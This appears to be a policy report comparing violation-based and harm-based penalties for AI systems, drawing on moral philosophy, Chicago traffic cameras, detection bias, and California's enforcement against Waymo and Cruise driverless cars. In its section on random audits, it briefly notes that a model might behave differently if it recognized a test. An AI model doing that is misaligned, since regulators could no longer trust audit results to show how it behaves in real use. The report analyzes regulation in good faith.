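A better test would introduce protected reporting at different times in different places, as governments did with speed cameras, and measure harm using data that doesn't depend on the reports. Driverless cars would suit this test well because injury crashes are common enough to count, and police and hospitals record many of them independently. An independent count of harms would be much harder to get for general-purpose AI, whose developers now have some legal duties to report incidents. Without one, a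 regulator that sees incident reports double can't tell whether the systems have become more dangerous or developers are reporting a larger share of incidents.

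## Whether detected violations are a fair basis for punishment

Penalties for violations fall most heavily on those being watched, while penalties for harm fall on those whose carelessness happened to hurt someone. Either approach can penalize one developer far more than another that behaved just as badly. Philosophers have debated the unfairness of punishing luck for decades, and studies of traffic tickets show the effects of penalties that depend on who gets noticed.

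### Two drivers with bad brakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the way. Most people blame that driver more, and only that driver will owe damages, although neither controlled where a child was standing.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in two articles in the 1970s. It arises because most people accept the Control Principle, the idea that we can morally judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. If two people differ only in ways that neither could control, we should judge them equally. Yet we regularly blame people more when their actions turn out badly. Williams called this "moral luck," a phrase he expected to sound like a contradiction.

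If the Control Principle is true and punishment should match blame, fining only the driver who hit the child is unfair. But a strict version of the principle would make act-based sanctions unfair too. Nagel pointed out that luck affects the situations people face as well as the results of what they do. Whether a driver speeds depends partly on the roads between home and work, and whether police notice depends on where they put their cameras. Nagel thought that removing everything affected by luck would leave almost nothing to judge. Luck alone therefore can't settle which policy is fairer.

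Harm is evidence of carelessness, which is one defense of harm-based sanctions, but it is often weak evidence. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and a careless developer has a 2% chance of injuring someone in a year, compared with 1% for a careful one. If a regulator punished every developer whose system injured someone, on average a third of those punished would be careful. Test records and logs would usually be better evidence of carelessness.

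People also tend to read too much into bad results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, who asked participants to judge people whose similar actions had turned out differently. Participants who compared the two cases side by side tended to blame both people equally. Those who saw only one case were harsher when the result was worse, mainly because they thought the person had been more negligent. A jury in an injury case also sees only one case, and never hears about the equally careless developer whose system hurt nobody.

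A more promising reply is to base compensation on the harm caused and punishment on the act. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that someone who causes harm is responsible for more things than someone who gets lucky, but isn't more blameworthy. On this view, the driver who hit the child should pay the medical bills, because somebody has to and the child did nothing wrong, but both drivers should owe the same fine for bad brakes.

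Henning Jensen argued that everyone takes some risks, and that blaming people as harshly for all of them as for the few that end badly would demand an impossible standard of care. This is a good reason not to punish every bad driver like one who has killed someone. It is a weaker argument against a small fine that reflects the average danger of the act.

### A lottery whose odds match the danger

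In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis offered an unusual defense of punishing people according to results. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious and create equal danger, but Dee hits and Dum misses. The law punishes Dee for murder and gives Dum a much shorter sentence. Lewis found the standard justifications for this difference inadequate. For example, the law can't deter successful murders separately from attempted ones, because an attacker doesn't choose whether to succeed.

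Lewis asked readers to imagine that courts instead punished attempted murder with an open lottery. Someone who had created an 80% risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and would be executed if they drew a short one. For a 40% risk, there would be four short straws and six long ones. Everyone who had created the same risk would face the same odds, whether or not the victim died.

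He then changed the lottery one step at a time. A court could replace the straws with an exact reenactment of the crime, in which the criminal would lose if the stand-in victim died. Next, it could skip the reenactment and use the crime itself. The criminal would get the harsher penalty if the real victim died and the milder one if the victim lived, which is what the law already does. Lewis saw no step at which the system became less just. In the final version, the court also doesn't have to estimate the risk, because the criminal's odds automatically match the victim's. Harm-based fines have the same advantage when a regulator doesn't know how dangerous an act is.

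Lewis was not convinced by his own defense. He noted that we accept lotteries as fair in other settings, such as when a burden can't be divided. But he suspected that "truth and justice are still somehow on the side of 'No.'" He concluded that the practice is most likely unjust, though he could not explain why.

*Philosophy of Law Fall 2019*, course notes from Pomona College, includes a student's objection that a reversed lottery, in which courts punish Dum more than Dee, should be just as fair because both would still have faced the same odds. But reversing the lottery would break the link between danger and punishment. A shooter who had created an 80% risk would have only a 20% chance of the harsher penalty. Lewis said that the reversal would work only if the risk was 50% or nobody cared whether the chance of the harsher penalty matched the risk.

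A stronger objection applies to fines, because money is easy to divide. The state can fine every developer that takes a risk a small amount instead of fining the unlucky one a large amount, unless finding and processing the others would cost too much.

Luck also matters less to a company that takes the same risk many times. If a company commits 1,000 unsafe acts and each has a 10% chance of causing harm, it will usually cause between 80 and 120 harms. Two equally careless companies would therefore pay similar amounts under harm-based sanctions. These sanctions are least fair when the harm is rare and severe. If one in 33,000 illegal passes of a school bus kills a child, a company with 1,000 passes has a 3% chance of killing anyone. Out of 100 such companies, about three would be penalized for a death and the other 97 would not.

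Getting caught for a violation is also a lottery, but the odds of being caught don't necessarily rise with the danger of the violation. When punishment depends on harm, a shooter who aims carefully is more likely to kill, and so more likely to face the harsher penalty. A driver's chance of getting a ticket can depend instead on which street has a camera or whom an officer decides to stop.

### Who gets Chicago's tickets

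Chicago monitors drivers with speed and red-light cameras at close to 300 locations. In 2022, the news organization ProPublica analyzed about 3.1 million camera tickets issued to city residents between 2015 and 2019. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of the city's households but received 38% of the tickets. Households in those ZIP codes averaged about four tickets, more than twice the rate in majority-white ZIP codes, even though the city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighborhoods.

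Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago found a similar pattern in a study for the city. According to Streetsblog Chicago's *UIC Study* (2022), the difference remained after they accounted for income, the number of nearby cameras, access to grocery stores and several other factors. Ticketing also varied by location, with the 13% of red-light cameras within 350 feet of an expressway issuing 31% of red-light tickets.

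ProPublica compared two speed cameras on roads with the same 30 mph limit. One was on a four-lane road beside a steel plant in a majority-Black neighborhood, where reporters saw no pedestrians in half an hour. The other was on a two-lane road beside a park in a whiter, richer area, where drivers had to steer around a concrete pedestrian island. In 2020, the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five.

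Wide roads don't explain the overall pattern, though. Streetsblog Chicago's *Road widths aren't to blame for Chicago's racial disparities* (2022) counted the lanes at 160 speed cameras and found that 47% of those in majority-Black areas were on roads with at least four lanes, compared with 65% in majority-white areas. ProPublica's finding that the ten busiest cameras were all on four-lane roads, six of them in majority-Black areas, does not contradict this, because ten extreme cases reveal little about a typical camera. ProPublica's main figures also depend on where a car's owner lives, and people get tickets outside their own neighborhoods.

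Time on the road also affects how many tickets people get. Black and Latino workers were less able to work from home during the pandemic, and in 2020 the ticket rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white ones.

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared tickets with the people driving on each road, estimated from cellphone location data, instead of the households in each neighborhood. The racial gap in camera tickets was much smaller by this measure. *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, an article by the same researchers, reports that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of camera tickets but were about 70% of the drivers police stopped.

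The word "unbiased" is a little too strong. The researchers inferred the race of ticketed drivers from the neighborhood where the city mailed the ticket, and they couldn't explain the remaining four-point gap. David Levinson, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) that bias might affect where authorities put cameras. But the comparison is good evidence that camera tickets match the racial mix of drivers on a road much better than police enforcement does.

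### Drivers at the same speed

A difference in police stops could still reflect a difference in driving. To rule that out, researchers need to know how fast people were driving when police did not stop them. Aggarwal and colleagues got this information from the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose drivers must run an app that tracks their location (*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, *Science*, 2025).

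The study covered 222,838 drivers in Florida between 2017 and 2020. The app recorded each car's position every ten seconds, and the researchers calculated its speed from the distance between readings. They used about 19.4 million of the readings and matched the drivers to state records of speeding tickets. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket when traveling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines.

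Earlier studies mostly compared people whom police had already stopped. If officers stop minority drivers at any speed but only the fastest white drivers, that comparison can hide much of the bias. The Lyft data avoids this problem because it also includes drivers who weren't stopped.

Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat speeding could explain the gap, and they suggest that animus against minorities caused it. Their evidence that police treated drivers unequally is stronger than their evidence about police motives, which they did not observe. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing an earlier version of the study, cautions that the results may not apply to other drivers or states.

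Detection bias varies from place to place. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops with measured driving in ten American cities. For the same amount of driving and speeding, police in Mesa made more stops in areas with more nonwhite residents, while police in Houston made more in whiter areas. A regulator therefore can't measure detection bias in one place and apply the same correction everywhere.

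Biased detection also distorts records of repeat offenses. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the Lyft researchers argue that such records reflect both how often people reoffend and how closely police watch them. If fines rise with each repeat offense, the drivers whom police watch most will get more tickets and pay more for each one.

### What a camera can't make fair

A speed camera removes officers' choice of which speeding drivers to stop, and that choice probably caused the gap in Florida. Officials still decide where to put the camera, when to run it and how far above the limit a driver can go without a ticket.

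Each of these choices affected Chicago's records. In Latino neighborhoods, 71% of speed cameras were near schools, compared with 41% citywide. School cameras run for fewer hours than park cameras, and Sutton and Tilahun thought this was why cameras in Latino areas recorded less speeding. In March 2021, the city lowered its ticketing threshold from 10 mph over the limit to 6. Speed-camera tickets rose 273% that year, according to Tucker's *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*. Tickets alone would have made drivers look far more reckless, but city officials told ProPublica that average speeds near the cameras had fallen by about 1 mph since the change.

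Flat fines are another source of unfairness. A Chicago ticket for going at least 11 mph over the limit costs $100, or up to $244 if the driver pays late. Low-income residents incur extra penalties on almost half of their tickets, compared with 17% for upper-income residents. If every late ticket reached $244, the average ticket would cost a low-income driver about $170 and an upper-income driver about $124.

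Removing the cameras would not necessarily be fairer to Black residents, who die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents. Sutton and Tilahun estimated that speed cameras reduced serious and fatal crashes by 15%, but crashes rose well above the expected number at 16 of the 101 camera sites they studied. Fining drivers at those 16 sites is hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Two developers with equal violations

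The same problem would affect AI developers if a regulator could observe some of them more easily than others. Suppose firms A and B each commit 1,000 violations, and the regulator detects 50% of A's and 10% of B's. With a flat fine of $10,000 per detected violation, A pays $5 million and B pays $1 million.

Setting the fine at *f* = *h*/*p* would correct this. If each violation causes $5,000 of expected harm, the fine would be $10,000 for A and $50,000 for B, and each would pay $5 million. The table shows what happens if the regulator doesn't know the true detection probabilities.

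| How the regulator sets the fine | Fine for A | Fine for B | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Uses the true probabilities | $10,000 | $50,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Assumes 30% for both firms | $16,667 | $16,667 | $8.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Overestimates B's probability as 25% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $5 million | $2 million |

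Using the average probability raises the total to the right amount, but A still pays five times as much as B. Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages* that few, if any, legal systems adjust penalties to each defendant's chance of punishment. They more often fine everyone the same amount, such as $100 for failing to stop at a stop sign.

Even correctly scaled fines may seem unfair when violations are rare. If each firm commits one violation and the regulator catches both, A owes $10,000 and B owes $50,000 for the same act. Their expected fines were equal, but Lewis found this kind of equality hard either to accept or to reject.

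A high flat fine can avoid the problem if the rule is clear and firms can be sure of obeying it. Suppose preventing each violation costs $3,000. With a $10,000 fine, A expects to pay $5,000 per violation and complies, while B expects to pay only $1,000 and doesn't. With a $40,000 fine, B expects to pay $4,000, so both firms comply and neither is fined. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact detection probabilities, only that B's is at least 7.5%.

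But high fines are dangerous if the regulator sometimes accuses innocent firms. Craswell notes that when careful parties still face some chance of liability, an excessive penalty makes them spend too much on avoiding it. *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* finds that the best penalty may also be lower than the maximum if an authority can't tell beforehand who will be hard to catch.

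Firm A might run its model on its own servers, while Firm B lets anyone download its model. The regulator can demand A's logs, but many of B's violations happen on other people's computers. A flat fine would then give A a financial reason to publish its model, even though it would then lose control of it. However, outside researchers can test a downloaded model without asking its developer. B's violations might therefore be harder to detect in everyday use but easier to find in testing, so the regulator would need to estimate a separate detection probability for each kind of violation.

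The number of people using a model also affects how many of its violations are detected. A model with 100 million users will attract more complaints and press attention than one with 10,000 users, even if both break rules equally often per user. A large developer may deserve more fines because its model does more harm in total, but not simply because more people are looking for its mistakes.

Close monitoring also produces more false accusations. Suppose, as before, that a model answers a billion requests a day and 1,000 of its answers break a rule. An automated detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other answers. It would flag 900 real violations and about 10,000 answers that broke no rule, so 92% of its accusations would be false. At $10,000 per fine, the false accusations would cost the developer $100 million a day. A competitor whose answers nobody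 can scan would face none of these accusations. The regulator would need someone to check each flag before imposing a fine, as a contractor does with Chicago's camera footage.

### Correcting for unequal detection

Random audits are the best way to learn whether one firm breaks more rules than another. Suppose firms A and B each produced one million answers, of which 1,000 broke the rules. If the regulator checks 100,000 random answers from each firm, it will find about 100 violations at each. It could fine the firms $50,000 per violation found, so each would pay about $5 million. It could also compare the audits with its ordinary records, which contain 500 violations by A and 100 by B, and learn that it had been detecting about 50% of A's violations and 10% of B's.

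The samples have to be large. If the regulator checked only 10,000 answers from each firm, it would expect 10 violations at each but could easily find 7 at one and 13 at the other. Audits also require real answers, and there may be no record of those for a downloaded model. The regulator could give both models the same random test questions, but that would reveal less about how people use them, and a model might behave differently if it recognized the test.

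A regulator can still target the firms it suspects, as Gujarat's did, but it should compare firms only on the results of random inspections. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* concludes that increasing detection can be better than raising fines when the same penalty deters some people too much and others too little.

Rates are better than counts for comparing firms of different sizes. A fleet with 100 violations in 100 million miles is doing better than one with 50 in 10 million. But a rate doesn't correct for unequal detection. A and B both have a true rate of 1,000 violations per million answers, yet their recorded rates are 500 and 100. The choice of denominator also matters, as it did in Chicago, where the gap was much larger per household than per driver on the road. A fleet could lower its rate by adding easy highway miles without making its city driving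 safer. Fines should still depend on the number of violations, because a huge fleet with a low rate can injure many people.

Scaling fines to income makes sense for people, because a $100 fine can cause hardship for a poor driver while barely affecting a rich one. In 2022, Chicago began offering low-income residents a 50% discount, which reduced their smallest speeding fine from $35 to $17.50. Sutton and Tilahun also recommended capping late fees.

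The case for scaling fines to a company's revenue is weaker. A company that maximizes profit compares the expected fine with the cost of compliance, however rich it is. If the fine per violation were 0.001% of annual revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $500,000 and one with $10 million would pay $100. If the violation causes $5,000 of harm, the first fine is far too high and the second far too low. Revenue is more useful for setting penalties for breaches of process duties, such as missing a safety report, because even one such breach by a large developer could affect millions of users.

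A right to contest penalties protects firms from false accusations only if they can afford to use it. If challenging a $10,000 fine costs $15,000, an innocent firm will pay the fine. A large developer facing 1,000 accusations based on the same faulty detector can spread the cost of proving the detector unreliable across all of them, while a small developer facing three can't. The regulator could reduce this disadvantage by paying the costs of successful challenges and canceling every other fine that resulted from the same fault.

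An appeal is much less useful against selective enforcement. A minority driver in Florida who contests a speeding ticket might find that the officer measured the speed correctly. To show unequal treatment, the driver would need data on speeding drivers whom police didn't stop, which Lyft had but an ordinary defendant does not. Washington State requires cities that install new speed cameras to produce an equity report after a pilot period, according to ProPublica. An AI regulator could similarly publish its audit results alongside its fines, so that developers could check whether competitors with the same violation rate had paid less.

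## How driverless cars are penalized for violations and near misses

Driverless cars are the clearest case of governments penalizing AI systems for unsafe acts that hurt nobody. In California, cities ticket the cars for illegal parking, police can write up moving violations, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, can limit where and when they drive. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 also require companies to report some events that resemble near misses.

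### Parking tickets in San Francisco

San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, when it had far fewer cars.

| Period | Tickets | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
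|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | 5.2 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 4,131 | 1,200 | 6.3 |

The first fleet size is from Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024*, the second from a blog post, Ottenheimer's *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites* (2026), and the third, which covers the whole Bay Area, from Herger's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026). All three are rough, and probably closer to end-of-period figures than to averages. If the fleet grew steadily from 300 to 800 cars during 2025 and averaged 1,000 in the first half of 2026, the rate was 7.6 tickets per car in both years. Fleet growth could then explain the whole increase since 2025, though not the jump from 2024. Each car may also have made more trips, or parking officers may have watched Waymo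 more closely. There is no sign that the fines made Waymo park better.

At the 2026 rate, Waymo would pay about $870,000 a year, or $2 per car per day. By September 2025, it was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California. If half of those were in San Francisco, the fines would cost about 15 cents a trip.

Ottenheimer argues that a fine that changes nothing is really a permit. But in the economic model, a fine is supposed to work like a price, so it can be high enough even if violations continue, as long as Waymo pays for the harm it causes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in 2024 Waymo's cars delayed the city's transit service by more than two hours in total by parking illegally or colliding with transit vehicles. If each delayed bus carried 40 people who valued their time at $20 an hour, two hours of delay cost them $1,600, far less than the $65,065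 Waymo paid in fines that year. That estimate leaves out the harm to cyclists forced into traffic and to people waiting for first responders whom Waymo's cars delayed, and a serious delay to one ambulance could do more harm than all the bus delays.

Three locations account for 15% of the tickets. Waymo got 577 at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, about one a day. If 200 Waymo cars stopped there every day, one $115 ticket would average 58 cents per stop, so the company would have little financial reason to have them stop around the corner instead.

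Herger blames the city's shortage of curb space, which can leave a car with no legal place to stop near its passenger. If that is the cause, higher fines would mostly make riders walk further, and the city might do better to create loading zones at the busiest addresses. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* that Waymo had received 64 tickets in Austin for stopping in tow-away zones, and that its parking fines there totaled $9,325.

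### Police notices without a fine

Parking tickets are also weak evidence about penalties for dangerous driving, since most are for being in the way. Until recently, California's police could not ticket a driverless car for moving violations such as running a red light, because the ticket had to go to a human driver. A 2024 law, AB 1777, let them issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead.

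The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes what happens when an officer sees a driverless car break a traffic rule. The officer writes a notice listing the alleged violation, the license plate, and the time and place, and leaves it with the car's registration papers. The company has 72 hours to give the notice to the DMV. If the officer thought the car posed a clear danger of injury, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV can then ask the company for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

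The Assembly paper says this began on 1 January 2026, but heise's *Waymo* gives July 2026. July seems more likely for the working system, because the DMV did not adopt the rules that set it up until 28 April and said that some would take effect later.

The notices have no set penalty, and according to the Assembly paper, it is unclear what action, if any, the DMV may take after receiving one. The police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may learn of a violation only if the company itself forwards the notice. A company that withheld a notice would be breaking a reporting rule, but the chance of detection could be close to zero. Having the police send a copy directly to the DMV would fix this with little extra work.

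It would be hard to apply to driverless cars the penalties for human drivers, who pay fines and lose their licenses after a certain number of violations. A fleet that drives 30 million miles a year covers as much distance as 2,500 people who each drive 12,000. If the limit were four violations per driver and the state treated the fleet as one driver, four violations would take every car off the road. If the state treated it as 2,500 drivers, the company could commit almost 10,000 violations before losing its license, even if all of them came from one fault that it never fixed. A better trigger for suspension would be a fault that recurs after the company has said it is fixed.

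The notices could still matter because the DMV can restrict a company's permit, and repeated notices about the same mistake would help it decide when to do so.

The consequence of driving into an emergency is more definite. Under the new rules, local emergency officials can electronically order companies to keep out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. A violation may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A San Francisco supervisor wanted fines as well, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A fine would suit an offense too minor to justify suspending a whole service, such as briefly blocking a fire engine.

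### When the only penalty was losing the permit

Before April 2026, the DMV's only way to punish a company for breaking its rules was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It had done this to two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

In October 2021, a test car run by the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV quickly took away the company's permit. NHTSA found that tiny rounding errors had shut down the software and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai fixed the code immediately, and its recall covered only three vehicles. The DMV let it resume testing by late 2022, with a safety driver in the car.

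The DMV treated Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, more leniently at first. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service.

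This sanction was partly for the harm and partly for the incomplete account, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed. A comparison with Waymo suggests that candor matters. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and kept its permit. But that crash was also less severe, since the child's injuries were minor and the car did not drag anyone.

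The Cruise crash also supports the argument that harm can expose dangers nobody thought to look for. Counting traffic violations would probably not have revealed that the car might drag someone trapped underneath it, because the dragging required an unusual chain of events.

A penalty this severe can deter poorly if the regulator is reluctant to use it. If losing a permit would cost a company $500 million, but the DMV would revoke it after only one in 1,000 dangerous incidents, the expected penalty is $500,000 per incident. A restriction that costs the company $5 million and follows one incident in five has an expected penalty of $1 million per incident, so it deters twice as much.

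Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, limit its hours, require a safety driver, or bar its cars from driving in certain areas, on certain types of road or in certain weather. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it fixed the problem.

### The freeway restriction on Waymo

The DMV used these powers against Waymo in November 2026, after the company's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The first entries in the table come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

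| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it makes operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
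| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving with new software. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo's cars have eight more closed-lane incidents. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. |
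| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. |

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame and Interstate 280 incidents to 5 and 6 November. The later dates are more likely to be right, because they match both a local report, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), and the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

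In the spring, Waymo's software sometimes failed to recognize construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A passenger in one incident wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it seemed to be in one. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June. The cars returned to freeways gradually, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, was still reporting their return on 29 July.

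The first recall involved no reported injuries or deaths, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo also reported no injuries or deaths in the later incidents, which involved no collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A purely harm-based policy would therefore have imposed no penalty.

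That record is weak evidence of how dangerous the entries were. The filings describe 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Even if each of the 24 had a 10% chance of injuring someone, there would be an 8% chance that none of them did. Without waiting for an injury, the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because there were workers, vehicles and equipment in the zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

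Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents." It provides more than half a million trips a week, so 11 entries in 40 days is about one in every 260,000 trips. Most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, so it would be more useful to know how often a car that meets a closure drives into it. The recall filings don't give that figure.

Neither recall was much of a penalty, because Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, while an ordinary carmaker has to contact owners and pay dealers for repairs. The updates also don't always work. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the first recall, as they had kept passing school buses after the 2025 recall.

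Waymo also recalled its fleet in November over how its cars handle intersections where people direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, and a collision occurred after the officer was temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

The freeway restriction gives Waymo a much stronger financial reason to act than its San Francisco parking fines, which total about $17,000 a week. If a tenth of Waymo's trips would have used a freeway and the restriction costs the company $5 on each of those, it would lose about $250,000 a week. Only part of that loss comes directly from the DMV, because Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. Unlike a one-time fine, the cost grows until the company fixes the problem, and the DMV doesn't need to estimate the harm from each entry.

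The restriction also lets the DMV, rather than Waymo, decide when the cars are ready. After the incidents in May, Waymo's safety committee stopped freeway driving until the company was satisfied that it had addressed the causes. This time, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

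Collecting that evidence could be slow. At the autumn's rate, the whole fleet would have to drive on freeways for about 11 days without entering a closure before luck became an unlikely explanation. A hundred test cars would need more than a year to cover the same distance. Driving the test cars at closures on purpose would be much faster. If the old software entered one closure in ten, about 30 correct responses in a row would be good evidence of improvement, provided the closures were as varied as real ones. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

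On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix and had not resumed freeway service. The DMV has not said how long its review will take.

### Reports of hard braking and stranded cars

Serious injuries are too rare for a regulator to learn much from them about which driverless cars are dangerous. Companies have reported 218 injury crashes to NHTSA since 2021, according to the California State Assembly. Only seven involved serious injuries, and there were also two deaths. The DMV's new reporting rules are meant to supply more frequent evidence.

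A company must report a hard-braking event if its car, driving itself on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, meets two conditions:

- it brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of a falling object, for at least half a second; and
- it loses at least 3 meters per second of speed, or about 7 mph.

The report must give the location, the type of object that the car was braking for and how much speed it lost.

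The reporting rule covers only some near misses. Hard braking for a child on a 25 mph street doesn't have to be reported. The rule also applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, so it doesn't cover commercial trips under a deployment permit, which carry most passengers. A car that fails to notice a danger might not brake at all, and Waymo's school-bus passes and closed-lane entries would have to appear in the data only if the car also braked hard.

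Fining companies for each report would be a mistake, because hard braking is often the right response. A car going 35 mph needs about 25 meters to stop if it brakes gently enough to avoid a report, but only about 15 meters if it brakes at 8 meters per second squared. If a company programmed its cars to avoid reports, they could hit someone standing 20 meters ahead.

Needless hard braking is dangerous too. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's hard braking in December 2022, after several such crashes, and closed it in August 2024 after a software recall. A regulator can find this problem by checking the reports for what the cars braked for. If they made a hundred stops for drifting plastic bags, the regulator would have reason to demand new software, though the same number of stops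 for pedestrians might be a sign of careful driving.

Companies must also report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. They must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Before this rule, the DMV learned of such cases only from social media and the news. Relying on those sources would have favored a company whose cars broke down late at night, when few people were around to notice.

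The definition of an immobilization leaves out cars that eventually move on their own. During a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. But according to the Assembly paper, the cars completed their trips and returned to their depot, so many of those stops might not count as immobilizations. A company that had to pay for each immobilization might leave a stuck car in the road, hoping it would start moving again, instead of sending someone to fetch it. Counting every stop longer than two minutes would remove that incentive.

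A count of immobilizations can also include events that are not the company's fault. In 2023, activists disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. It is safe for a car to stop when something covers its sensors, and penalizing those stops would favor companies whose cars keep driving.

The new reports replace an older measure, the disengagement, which companies recorded when a car's self-driving system failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. A company could improve its record by telling test drivers to intervene less, which might make testing more dangerous. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which is a narrower event and probably harder to hide, since a malfunction leaves traces in the car's records.

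### Whether penalties slow down a safer technology

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. If that is right, a penalty that keeps its cars off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will drive themselves or ride with a human driver instead.

Parking fines of 15 cents a trip are too small to have much effect on how many people use Waymo. The freeway restriction is more likely to reduce use. Suppose it shifts a million miles a week from Waymo to human drivers, who have 0.5 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. Before the restriction, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes about twice a week. The restriction would prevent more injury crashes than it added if each entry had at least a 26% chance of causing one. If the difference in crash rates were only 0.1 per million miles,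 the threshold would fall to about 5%.

Nobody outside Waymo has published the figures needed to settle this, and the company's safety advantage on freeways is especially uncertain. Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles only in November 2025 and has stopped them for long periods since, so most of its safety record probably comes from surface streets. The comparison also depends on how people travel when freeway rides are unavailable. Many will take the same trip in a Waymo car on surface streets, which takes longer and exposes the car to more pedestrians and intersections.

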